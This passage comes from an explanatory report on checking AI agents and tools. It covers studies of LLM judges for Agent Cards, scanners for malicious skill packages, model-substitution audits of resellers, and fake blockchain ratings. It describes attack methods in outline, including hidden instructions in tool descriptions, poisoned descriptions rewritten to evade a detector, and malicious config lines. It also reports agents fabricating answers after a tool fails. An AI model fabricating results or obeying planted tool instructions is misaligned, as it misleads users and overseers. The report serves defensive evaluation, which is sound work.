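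The same rule would probably flag a PDF converter with a boastful description even if its claims were true, but it would not flag the empty converter with its original, plain description.

### Nine judges, one set of cards

Guirao Aguilera's group sent requests to 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people labelled each card independently and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

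The group then gave the cards to nine language models with the same prompt and counted suspicious and malicious cards together as "untrusted". It also tested the models on 260 synthetic cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to contain attacks of all ten kinds.

| Judge | Untrusted real cards found | Benign real cards flagged | Synthetic attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
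| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

Recall (the first column) means little without the false-positive rate (the second). Claude Haiku 4.5 found every untrusted card but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 is far more useful because it missed only three of the 28 untrusted cards and flagged just 14 of the 282 benign ones. With so few untrusted cards in the test, GPT-5.5's true recall could be from about 72% to 98%.

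Good results on real cards also don't guarantee good results on attacks. Mistral Nemo found 27 of the 28 untrusted real cards but only a quarter of the synthetic attacks. The synthetic cards were scored more strictly, because a judge had to call a malicious card malicious, not just suspicious. But Mistral Nemo also missed most of the cards for which "suspicious" would have been enough.

The paper's headline result is better than any in the table. It comes from a test of 600 altered cards, made by adding each of the ten attacks to each of 60 benign real cards. GPT-5.5 found 97.0% of the altered cards and flagged only one of the 60 originals (1.7%). That false-positive rate is probably too low, because all nine judges flagged a smaller share of the 60 originals than of the 282 benign cards from which they were randomly drawn. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 15% of the sample but 45.7% of the full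 set, a gap too large for chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. GPT-5.5's 5.0% rate on the full set is the safer figure.

All of these results concern the cards' text. The two people who labelled the real cards never tested the agents behind them, and the synthetic cards have no agents. So when GPT-5.5 finds 89% of the synthetic cards with deceptive skills, it is detecting text that looks deceptive. The annotators would have labelled a card "benign" if it falsely claimed, in sober language, to translate contracts, and a judge that passed it would have been counted as correct.

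### Why most alarms are false

How far one can rely on an alarm depends on how common bad cards are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cards are bad. At the rates measured on real cards, GPT-5.5 would flag about 89 of the 100 bad ones. It would also flag 5.0% of the 9,900 good ones, which is 495. Only about 15% of its 584 alarms would be right. In general, if p is the share of bad cards, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

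> r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Of the 310 real cards, 9% were untrusted, so 64% of GPT-5.5's alarms were correct. The example keeps the same judge and changes only the cards.

When bad cards are rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than high recall. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 would flag all 100 bad cards but raise about 4,600 alarms in total, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would flag only 82 of the bad cards but raise about 70 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be correct. Gemini's advantage is uncertain because its false-positive rate of 0.7% is based on two mistakes in 282 cards. If the true rate were 2%, only 29% of its alarms would be correct.

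An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still useful if someone can investigate it, because a flagged card is 15 times as likely to be bad as the average card. But blocking every flagged card would shut out five honest agents for each bad one. A pass is more reliable, since only about 0.1% of the cards that GPT-5.5 passed would be bad. In all these figures, "bad" means judged bad by someone who has only read the card.

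### How well do scanners find malicious skill packages?

A checker can inspect more in a skill package than in an Agent Card because the package's instructions and scripts are available. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, built a large test for *scanners*, the programs that check such packages automatically. They collected 703 packages that attackers had published on ClawHub, and two security researchers confirmed by hand that each was malicious.

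Two accounts had published 81% of the packages in the collection, and 86.3% of the packages used a false prerequisite, the trick behind the ClawHavoc campaign. Because the collection was so one-sided, the group had a language model write further malicious packages, covering 108 combinations of attack, hiding place and purpose. The group ran each one in an isolated environment and kept the 3,214 whose attack it could confirm. Adding these and 27 samples from the scanners' own test files brought the collection to 3,944 malicious packages. For comparison, the group used 4,000 of the most downloaded packages on ClawHub, which it treated as harmless.

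The table shows five of the twelve scanner configurations. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the formula above to a registry in which 1% of packages are malicious.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision in the test | Harmless packages flagged | Correct alarms if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 | 69% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 | 12% |
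| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 | 5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 | 2% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 | 4% |

In this test, VirusTotal and Snyk's scanner are usually right when they flag a package as malicious, but they miss more than two thirds of the malicious packages. The scanners that use a language model find far more of them but also raise hundreds of false alarms. Their precision is respectable only because half of the test packages were malicious.

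VirusTotal's four false alarms may also understate how often it flags harmless packages. The harmless packages in the test had all passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so the screening may have already removed some that VirusTotal would have wrongly flagged.

The choice of test packages can reverse the ranking of scanners. On the 703 published packages alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard at 74.0%. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, which are good at recognising known malware, and most of the 703 packages deliver known malware. It found 99.3% of the packages that install malware, but only three of the 33 that steal passwords and keys by other means. A company that tested scanners only on known cases would choose one that is good at finding past attacks.

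Most scanners detect prompt injections less reliably than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99% of the malicious code but 75% of the prompt injections. In the paper's results, Sentry's scanner still found 97.6% of the prompt injections, although the abstract states that the best scanner "collapses" on them.

Many false alarms arise because a harmless package can do the same things as a malicious one. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a library of research skills, describes a typical case in which a skill reads its own access key and calls its own service, and scanners report this as key theft. A PDF converter that openly uploads files to a cloud service would look much the same. Whether the upload is acceptable depends on what the description promises, so a checker has to read the code and the description together.

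### What a registry's own scan means

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanners that ClawHub runs before it publishes a package. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a set of fixed rules detects dangerous code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the risks in the package's instructions and the powers it requests. A language model, in nearly all cases GPT-5.5, then weighs the results and gives the final verdict. On 31 May 2026, it rated 25,504 of 67,453 packages suspicious (38%) and 206 malicious (0.3%).

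The three scanners rarely agree. Only 468 packages were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged packages were flagged by just one. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners look for different things. Of the packages whose final verdict was malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%, but SkillSpector had flagged 75% of those judged suspicious. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the scanners are right, because the final verdict is automated and draws on the scanners' results.

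*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. Two annotators examined 180 packages without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, they decided that 69 of the packages deserved a closer look. When the results were weighted to represent the 276 packages from which the sample was drawn, the scanners' recall ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%, so even the best scanner missed more than a third of the packages that the annotators would have flagged.

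That standard covers any concern that warrants human review, not only malice. The 276 packages were those whose archived files exactly matched the version in the registry, and they don't represent the whole registry. Still, "no threats found" on a ClawHub page is weak evidence unless the user knows which scanner was used and what it checked for.

### Comparing promises with powers

Malware scanners ask whether a package is dangerous, but a user may also want to know whether it does what it promises. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, built a checker that addresses this second question, among others. It draws up one list of capabilities from the documentation and another from the code. Each capability is a pair of a resource and a kind of access, such as "files, read" or "network, send". If D is the declared set and C the set found in the code, the program distinguishes four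 results:

| Result | Condition | Converter example |
|---|---|---|
| Match | D = C | Declares reading files, and reads files |
| Over-declaration | D ⊃ C | Declares reading files, but never opens one |
| Under-declaration | C ⊃ D | Declares reading files, but also sends data out |
| Mixed | The sets overlap, but each has something the other lacks | Declares reading and deleting files, but reads files and sends data out |

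The leaking converter is clearly under-declared. The empty converter is over-declared if it never opens the PDF. But if it opens the PDF, ignores the contents and returns filler, its capabilities match its description, because the pairs record what a program accesses, not whether it does its job. The description-code checker from the second section suits this case better because it compares the stated function itself with the code.

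SkillProbe audited the 2,500 most downloaded packages on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% as "conditional", meaning a person should review them. The paper concludes that over 90% of popular packages failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% that SkillProbe approved with minor findings.

The share of conditional verdicts also depends heavily on which language model does the audit. When eight models audited the same 20 packages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% of them as conditional, and GPT-5.2-Codex only 5%. All eight marked one package, nano-banana-pro, as conditional, which makes a real problem there more likely. The study didn't compare the verdicts with human judgement, so it's unclear which models were right about the other packages.

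The program also looks for packages that are dangerous only in combination. If one package fetches text from strangers and another runs commands, an attacker may be able to send a command through the first to the second. A checker that reads one package at a time can't detect this. *SkillProbe* reports 75,373 risky links among 499 packages, but it drew a link between any two packages that shared a type of risk. Two packages that both fetch untrusted text would count as linked even if neither could harm the other, so the number is weak evidence of how many attacks are possible.

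### Letting a small model find the suspicious passage

Having a capable model read every package in full is expensive, and the model can miss a malicious sentence among pages of harmless ones. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents a two-stage detector meant to solve both problems.

The detector first splits a package's text into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. It then has a very small language model read the whole text to understand its instructions, and records the model's *attention*, the internal weights that indicate how much the model draws on each word. It adds up these weights for each passage and sends the five passages with the highest totals to a more capable model, which judges whether any of them is malicious. The idea is that even a harmless-looking instruction has to attract a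 model's attention to have any effect.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious packages, the malicious passage ranked among the top five in 86% of cases and among the top ten in 95%. The complete detector found only 52% of the packages when the judge received five passages and 57% when it received ten. The main weakness was therefore the judge, which often received the malicious passage but classified it as harmless. The detector raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless packages in the test.

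The researchers then scanned 134,934 packages from three marketplaces for about $34, less than half the cost of having the same judge read everything. They reviewed 359 flagged packages by hand and found 131 malicious ones, 80 security tools that could be used for attack or defence, and 27 false alarms. They couldn't agree on the remaining 121.

The reported precision of 83% is the 131 malicious packages divided by the 158 that were either malicious or false alarms. This excludes the disputed packages, and if all of those were harmless, precision would be 47%. Either figure is high for a collection in which the detector confirmed only one malicious package per thousand. The detector achieves this precision with a strict threshold, which probably also causes it to miss many attacks. The number missed is unknown because the researchers didn't review a sample of the packages it had passed.

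Etteib and colleagues also compared their detector with existing scanners on 65 of the malicious packages. Their detector found 62, SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's scanner found 10. The comparison favours their detector because they had selected the packages for review from those their own methods had flagged.

Some of the packages the detector found show how little text an attack needs. One offered stock analysis, and its whole attack was a single line of configuration that sent every request through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read and alter the traffic. The detector can find such a line only if the line is in the text, since the detector doesn't target separate scripts.

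### Which converters does inspection catch?

The answer depends mainly on whether the inspector has the code.

| Converter | With the description only | With the code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Passes, apart from false alarms | Passes, apart from false alarms |
| Empty | Passes | Usually caught by comparing function and code |
| Leaking | Passes | Usually caught if the upload is in the code inspected |
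| Instructing | Often caught | Often caught, but the code adds little |
| Changing | Passes before the change | Usually passes before the change |

The honest, empty and leaking converters have identical descriptions, so no judge, however good, can tell them apart from the description alone. Making the judge stricter or more lenient only changes whether it flags all three or passes all three. Anyone who uses a converter on a remote server has only its description to go on, as does an agent that reads another agent's card.

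The instructing converter is the exception, because its orders are in the description. GPT-5.5 found all 35 synthetic Agent Cards that contained direct orders, while Mistral Nemo found 43% of them. But these orders were not written to get past a particular judge. In the *MCP-ITP* experiments, a program rewrote poisoned descriptions until a detector missed nearly all of them, which suggests that a determined attacker would escape detection much more often.

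An inspector who has the code can see that the empty converter never uses the contents of the PDF and that the leaking one sends the file elsewhere. The inspector can still miss the upload if it is in an outside library or in code the converter downloads later.

Inspecting the changing converter before use reveals its later behaviour only if the code already contains it, for example as an instruction to wait for a certain date. If the developer adds the behaviour in an update, the user has to inspect each update before installing it, which is impossible if the converter runs remotely.

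## What can be found by testing a tool or agent?

Testing means using a tool and checking what happens. It can expose an empty converter even when only the seller can read the code, and it can expose a leak if the right recordings are made. But a clean result only shows how the tool behaves under conditions like those tested. The agent that calls the tool is a poor substitute for a tester. In one experiment, agents missed about four in ten results that were plausible but wrong.

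### Three ways to test

The simplest test is a task whose answer the tester already knows, such as converting the one-page PDF that would distinguish the working converter from the empty one. It is easier to refute a claim with such tests than to confirm it. If a seller claims that 99.8% of pages come out right, about one page in 500 should be wrong, so six wrong pages in 300 would be strong evidence against the claim. Confirming it would take about 1,500 pages without an error.

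A second method is to plant data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, the tester might add a line to the PDF with a password that opens only a monitored dummy account. If someone later tries that password, a copy has leaked. The tester learns little if nobody tries it, because a thief may keep the file for months or never notice the password.

The third method is to run the tool on an isolated computer and record every file it opens and every connection it makes. The leaking converter is easy to catch because its description says that files stay on the user's computer, so any attempt to upload one contradicts it. A converter that openly uses a cloud service is harder to judge, because the tester has to work out what it sends.

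| Converter | Known answers | Planted data | Recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Empty | Fails | Passes | Fails only if it never opens the file |
| Leaking | Passes | Fails if someone uses the bait | Fails if it uploads during the run |
| Instructing | Passes | Fails if the agent obeys and someone uses the bait | Fails if an agent takes part and obeys |
| Changing | Passes before the change | Passes before the change | Passes before the change |

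To catch the converter that gives agents hidden instructions, the tester has to run it with an agent, because the converter's own code does nothing wrong. The result then depends on which model the agent uses. If an agent follows the hidden instructions in 1.5% of runs, a tester who does 20 runs has a 74% chance of missing the problem.

Recording works only on a computer the tester controls. When the converter is remote, the tester can see the file leave but not what the operator does with it, so of the three methods, only planted data can reveal a leak.

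### What a recorded run leaves out

A single run exercises only a small part of what a tool can do, so the 157 malicious packages that researchers confirmed by running them are a minimum. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skill packages from two marketplaces and ran all but three in isolation. An agent used each package, usually once, while the researchers recorded the programs it started, the tools it called and its network traffic. About half the packages contained something that could run commands on the computer, but the recordings showed only about one package in twelve doing so.

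Reading and running the packages turned up mostly different problems. A language model that read the files found signs of malice in 303 packages, and a second model that judged recordings of the runs found them in 44, with only 11 packages in both groups. Some of the 33 found only in the recordings may be false alarms, because two of the three warning patterns involved were already known to produce them. Running the packages also missed a script that a reader could find in several of them. The script permanently changes the agent's settings, but none of the packages' instructions mentioned it, so the agent never started it.

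A recording also doesn't show who caused an action. In a smaller group of packages, Pandey and colleagues repeated the run without the package, and the agent still ran commands and read environment variables every time. A tester therefore needs such a comparison run before blaming the package. (The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, and no outsider has evaluated it.)

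### What do 300 clean runs prove?

Suppose that a tool fails in a share p of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

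Even 1% may be too much. A company that converts 10,000 contracts could have up to 100 failures without contradicting the test.

The calculation also holds only if the test runs resemble later use. Converting the same file 300 times is closer to one test than to 300, because a program that handles a file correctly once will usually do so again. Results from 300 clean English documents are weak evidence of how the program will handle handwritten notes or Arabic scans.

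The calculation fails if the behaviour has a deliberate trigger. If the leaking converter uploads only files that contain the word "merger", or only after 1 January, tests without that word or before that date will not reveal the leak, however many are run. Testers can vary the files, dates and user accounts, but they have to guess what the trigger might be. Reading the code, if it is available, is a better way to find a trigger.

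The operator of a remote tool can see who sent a request and what it contains, and can give a suspected tester better service than ordinary customers. The best precaution is to make tests look like normal use. A company could send new, realistic documents from its ordinary account and mix them at random with real ones. If it keeps testing after buying the service, it may also catch a converter that stops working later. If one request in 20 is a test, a test will reveal the failure after about 20 requests on average.

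### Is it the advertised model?

An agent's seller may advertise the language model behind it, and companies also sell direct access to named models. A dishonest provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect this. They concentrated on a substitute that is hard to spot, a *quantized* version of the same model, which is compressed by storing its numbers less precisely.

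| Method | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | Trains a program to tell the two versions' texts apart | 49–52% correct, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model | Asks "Who are you?" and similar questions | Answers named the model family, but rarely the size or compression correctly |
| Equality test | Compares many answers with those of a trusted copy | Almost no detection when 20% of answers came from the compressed version |
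| Benchmark | Compares scores on standard questions | Scores mostly very close |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities behind each piece of text | Strongest signal, but requires a trusted copy and a provider that discloses the probabilities |

Cruder substitutions are easier to detect. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, the same kind of style classifier told different models apart correctly about 98% of the time.

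A substitution that benchmarks can't detect may not reduce quality much. For example, the compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original. But the compressed version of the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 15.2% on a mathematics test, against 20.4% for the original. In either case, a customer who paid for the original model did not receive it.

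A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The group concludes that no purely software-based method works reliably against a determined provider. (Special hardware can supply proof of which model ran, as the section on signatures and proofs explains.)

### Resellers under test

Resellers offer access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often at lower prices or in countries that those companies don't serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Their main method was *fingerprinting*, in which a program sends selected questions to each service and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

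In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In six of these, it was a weaker model. For example, what two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four others, the match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller is unlikely to do that to save money, so these four may be measurement errors or careless routing. In the last case, the match was another version of the same model.

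Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest samples and missed 5% of the substitutions. An equality test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At those rates, about one of the 24 offers would fail by mistake, on average. The rates may differ for real resellers, which may add hidden instructions or change settings in ways the test services did not. The researchers warn that a match supports a suspicion but does not prove it.

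A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model, but they answered about 37% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause. A customer who wants medical answers should therefore test the service on medical questions, even if it passes an identity check.

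Newer audits are cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on the fact that models asked to pick a number or a colour at random give some answers more often than others. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. A standard statistical test then shows whether the differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

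Those figures apply when the reseller always uses the substitute. If it does so for only a share π of requests, the customer receives a mixture:

> answers = (1 − π) × advertised model + π × substitute

At π = 10%, the difference from the advertised model is a tenth as large, so as a rule of thumb, finding it takes about a hundred times as many requests. A more serious problem is that a reseller could easily recognize five odd questions that keep coming back and send them to the advertised model.

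A test can also raise an alarm when the model has not been swapped. Miao and colleagues found that hidden instructions or changed settings sometimes caused this. Another audit, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged 78% of cases with a different model, 8% of those with a small change in the randomness setting, and 61% of those in which the same model was set to reason for more or less time. A change in reasoning time may still matter to a customer who paid for long reasoning.

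### Does the agent notice a broken tool?

An agent usually notices when a tool reports an error, but is much less likely to notice when the tool returns something false. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel-booking services. In most runs, one tool call went wrong, returning either an error message or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

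The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message but only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. If they would have treated that share of results as problems anyway, they actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values. This rough correction is not in the paper, but it suggests that 58.8% overstates how often the agents detected wrong values.

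Models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than related models that don't, although they changed their next step more often. Kraishan also told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3, not the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

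The safeguards that software frameworks add would usually miss the empty converter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several of them, including a Google feature that retries a failed tool up to three times. These features start when a tool fails visibly, but the converter returns filler instead. An honest seller's tool can also return false results. *SHIELDA* (2025), a study of how agents handle errors, cites a service that found "no grocery stores" in populated areas because of a faulty query.

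When a tool returns nothing usable, the agent may make up the missing answer. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of such cases, depending on their instructions. Clear error messages largely prevented this. Adding one sentence that named a failure state the agent could report also reduced it about tenfold.

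This instruction addresses a different problem from Kraishan's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An agent without an answer can follow an instruction to report a failure, but one with a believable wrong answer first has to realise that something has failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) had more success with a second model that compared the agent's claims with the tools' actual output. This check can catch an agent that invents the text of a contract, but not one that repeats the empty converter's filler.

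### Do models trust tool results more than other text?

The best-known recent experiment doesn't show that models are more likely to accept a claim from a tool than the same claim in plain text. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which colour code belonged to an invented item. The model could name one of three codes or abstain. In the relevant runs, the conversation contained a false code.

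The model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it came as a tool result, but in none of 22 when it came as an earlier statement on the model's own side of the conversation. Labelling the tool result "unchecked" did not reduce false answers, which occurred in 15 of 24 trials. With the label, the model also used true information less often, and its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

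A repeat four days later found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. The model adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result and, as before, in none of 24 when it appeared in an assistant's statement.

A third study changed the interpretation. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One was a tool result and the other was plain text in the user's message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The model probably adopted the code because the task presented the text as a record to use, rather than because a tool had delivered it.

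The experiment used one model and one artificial task, and the model could not detect that the code was false. Giving the code from the only available record may be the sensible response, and Bronder does not claim that the model believed it. An agent that receives filler from the empty converter is in a similar position if it has no other source for the contract's text.

In a separate run, the model also had a tool for checking the code. It used this tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. But it had three advantages that an agent choosing among unknown converters lacks: the model gave up nothing by checking, the instructions invited it to check, and the checking tool was always right.

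### Advice that the buyer cannot judge

A user who doubts a converted contract can open the PDF and compare. But buyers of legal or medical advice often can't judge it even afterwards, because a patient may recover despite bad advice and a client may lose despite a good argument. Economists call such services *credence goods*. An agent that sells legal advice could lack the function it advertises, like the empty converter, and still keep its customers for years.

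Independent benchmarks help because experts have already settled the answers. A few questions can reveal a large difference. At the accuracy rates Zhang's group measured on MedQA, Google's service would answer about 17 of 20 questions correctly, and a reseller's would answer about 7. Distinguishing 84% accuracy from 82% would take thousands of questions. A benchmark also gives only an average, and exam questions state the relevant facts, which real clients may leave out.

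Checking an agent's answers against known correct ones is better than asking another AI model for its opinion. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two AI judges agreed only moderately when they classified agents' behaviour, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement rose to 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with known correct ones.

Asking the same question several times can reveal that a service is unreliable. If each answer were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority answer from three runs would be wrong only about 10% of the time. But repeated answers often share the same error. One MedQA question concerns a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her case. All three resellers gave the same wrong answer in all three runs, while Google's service was right each time.

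Taking the majority answer from repeated runs can also reject the correct one. On a question about securities law, DeepSeek's own service was right in the first run and gave the same wrong answer in the next two. The change was a useful warning that the answer might be unreliable, but a majority vote would have hidden it and selected the wrong answer.

A buyer can learn how good the advice is in real cases by paying an expert to review a random sample of it. If the expert finds no serious errors in 60 answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 5%, by the same arithmetic as for converters. The bound holds only if the seller doesn't know in advance which answers the expert will see and the expert can recognise a serious error.

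## Why are ratings and download counts not enough?

Ratings can drive out sellers whose failures customers notice, but users of the leaking converter receive correct text, so they would rate it highly. Ratings and download counts are also cheap to fake. In a study of public registries for AI agents on three blockchains, more than half of the reviewers on each showed signs of coordination, and the median cost of a rating ranged from about 0.3 to 5.5 US cents.

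### When does a good name keep a seller honest?

Reputation lets buyers drop bad sellers, and it gives sellers a reason not to become bad ones. Let G be what a seller gains by cheating, V the future profit that a good name brings compared with starting again under a new one, and q the chance that buyers discover the harm and connect it with that name. Cheating doesn't pay if

> q × V > G

Honest ratings work well for detecting the empty converter. Suppose that 90% of users would recommend a working converter, but only 10% would recommend an empty one, perhaps because they never opened the result. Each independent recommendation then divides the odds that the converter is empty by nine, and three recommendations divide them by 729. Ratings don't help detect the leaking converter, because its users recommend it as often as users of one that doesn't leak (q is close to zero in the formula).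 Even a thousand recommendations leave the odds of a leak unchanged.

Markets for tools and agents weaken the other terms too. A new seller has no record, so buyers must take a risk or shut out honest newcomers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), nobody could have told the twelve accounts behind the ClawHavoc campaign from legitimate new publishers in advance. If a new account is free and ratings for it cost almost nothing, V is small, because a seller with a ruined reputation can open another account. A seller can also earn a good record honestly and then use it for one harmful change with a large G, as the publishers of the cloned Paperclip skills did.

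Ratings and download counts are attached to a tool's name, but the software behind that name can change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses, and 370 had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping their name. Many of the moves may have been ordinary changes of hosting provider, but any trust the name has earned carries over to whatever now runs at the new address.

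### Three registries for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and from which nobody can delete past entries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it for agents that deal with strangers, and it has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It has three parts:

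- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and an owner, and links to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses.
- The *Reputation Registry* stores ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two free-text tags for what it measures, and it may link to further details, such as proof of payment.
- The *Validation Registry* is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating the job or by cryptographic proof (the subject of the next section).

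The third registry has so far been little more than a plan. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working version on the three blockchains they studied, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out because it was almost empty. This matters because the standard relies on validation and ratings to test sellers' claims. According to a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the blockchain can show which file belongs to which agent but "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

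Both drafts required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. This would have kept out strangers, but a seller could still have authorised fake customers, as noted in the later draft. A seller might also have refused to authorise a customer who seemed likely to complain. The version now in use has no such requirement. Anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it without showing that they have used it, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening a second account.

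### What the registries contain

Xiong's group collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on each to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
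| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with ratings only from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating (US cents) | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 7% had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the classification required only that the file list one, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file without a service. Across the three chains, 49,187 agents used the same trading agent template, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Reserving an identity before building the agent is legitimate, but it makes the number of registrations a poor guide to how many agents someone could hire.

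The ratings are hard to interpret even if they are honest. Some reviewers use a scale from 0 to 5 and others a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag, and hundreds of entries on Base are revenues in dollars. The standard's built-in summary takes the mean of whichever ratings the user selects. Because a rating can be almost any number, one reviewer can give an agent any average. If the agent has n ratings with mean m, the rating that moves the mean to a target t is

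> x = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of new ones could still change their mean substantially. On each chain, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

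A rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating there. Even in this market of very small payments, a false rating can therefore pay for itself.

Hardly any of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of them included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had made no payment of the type the study looked for, to any agent or anyone else. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file, so customers could not reach them through the registry.

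### How reliable are the flags?

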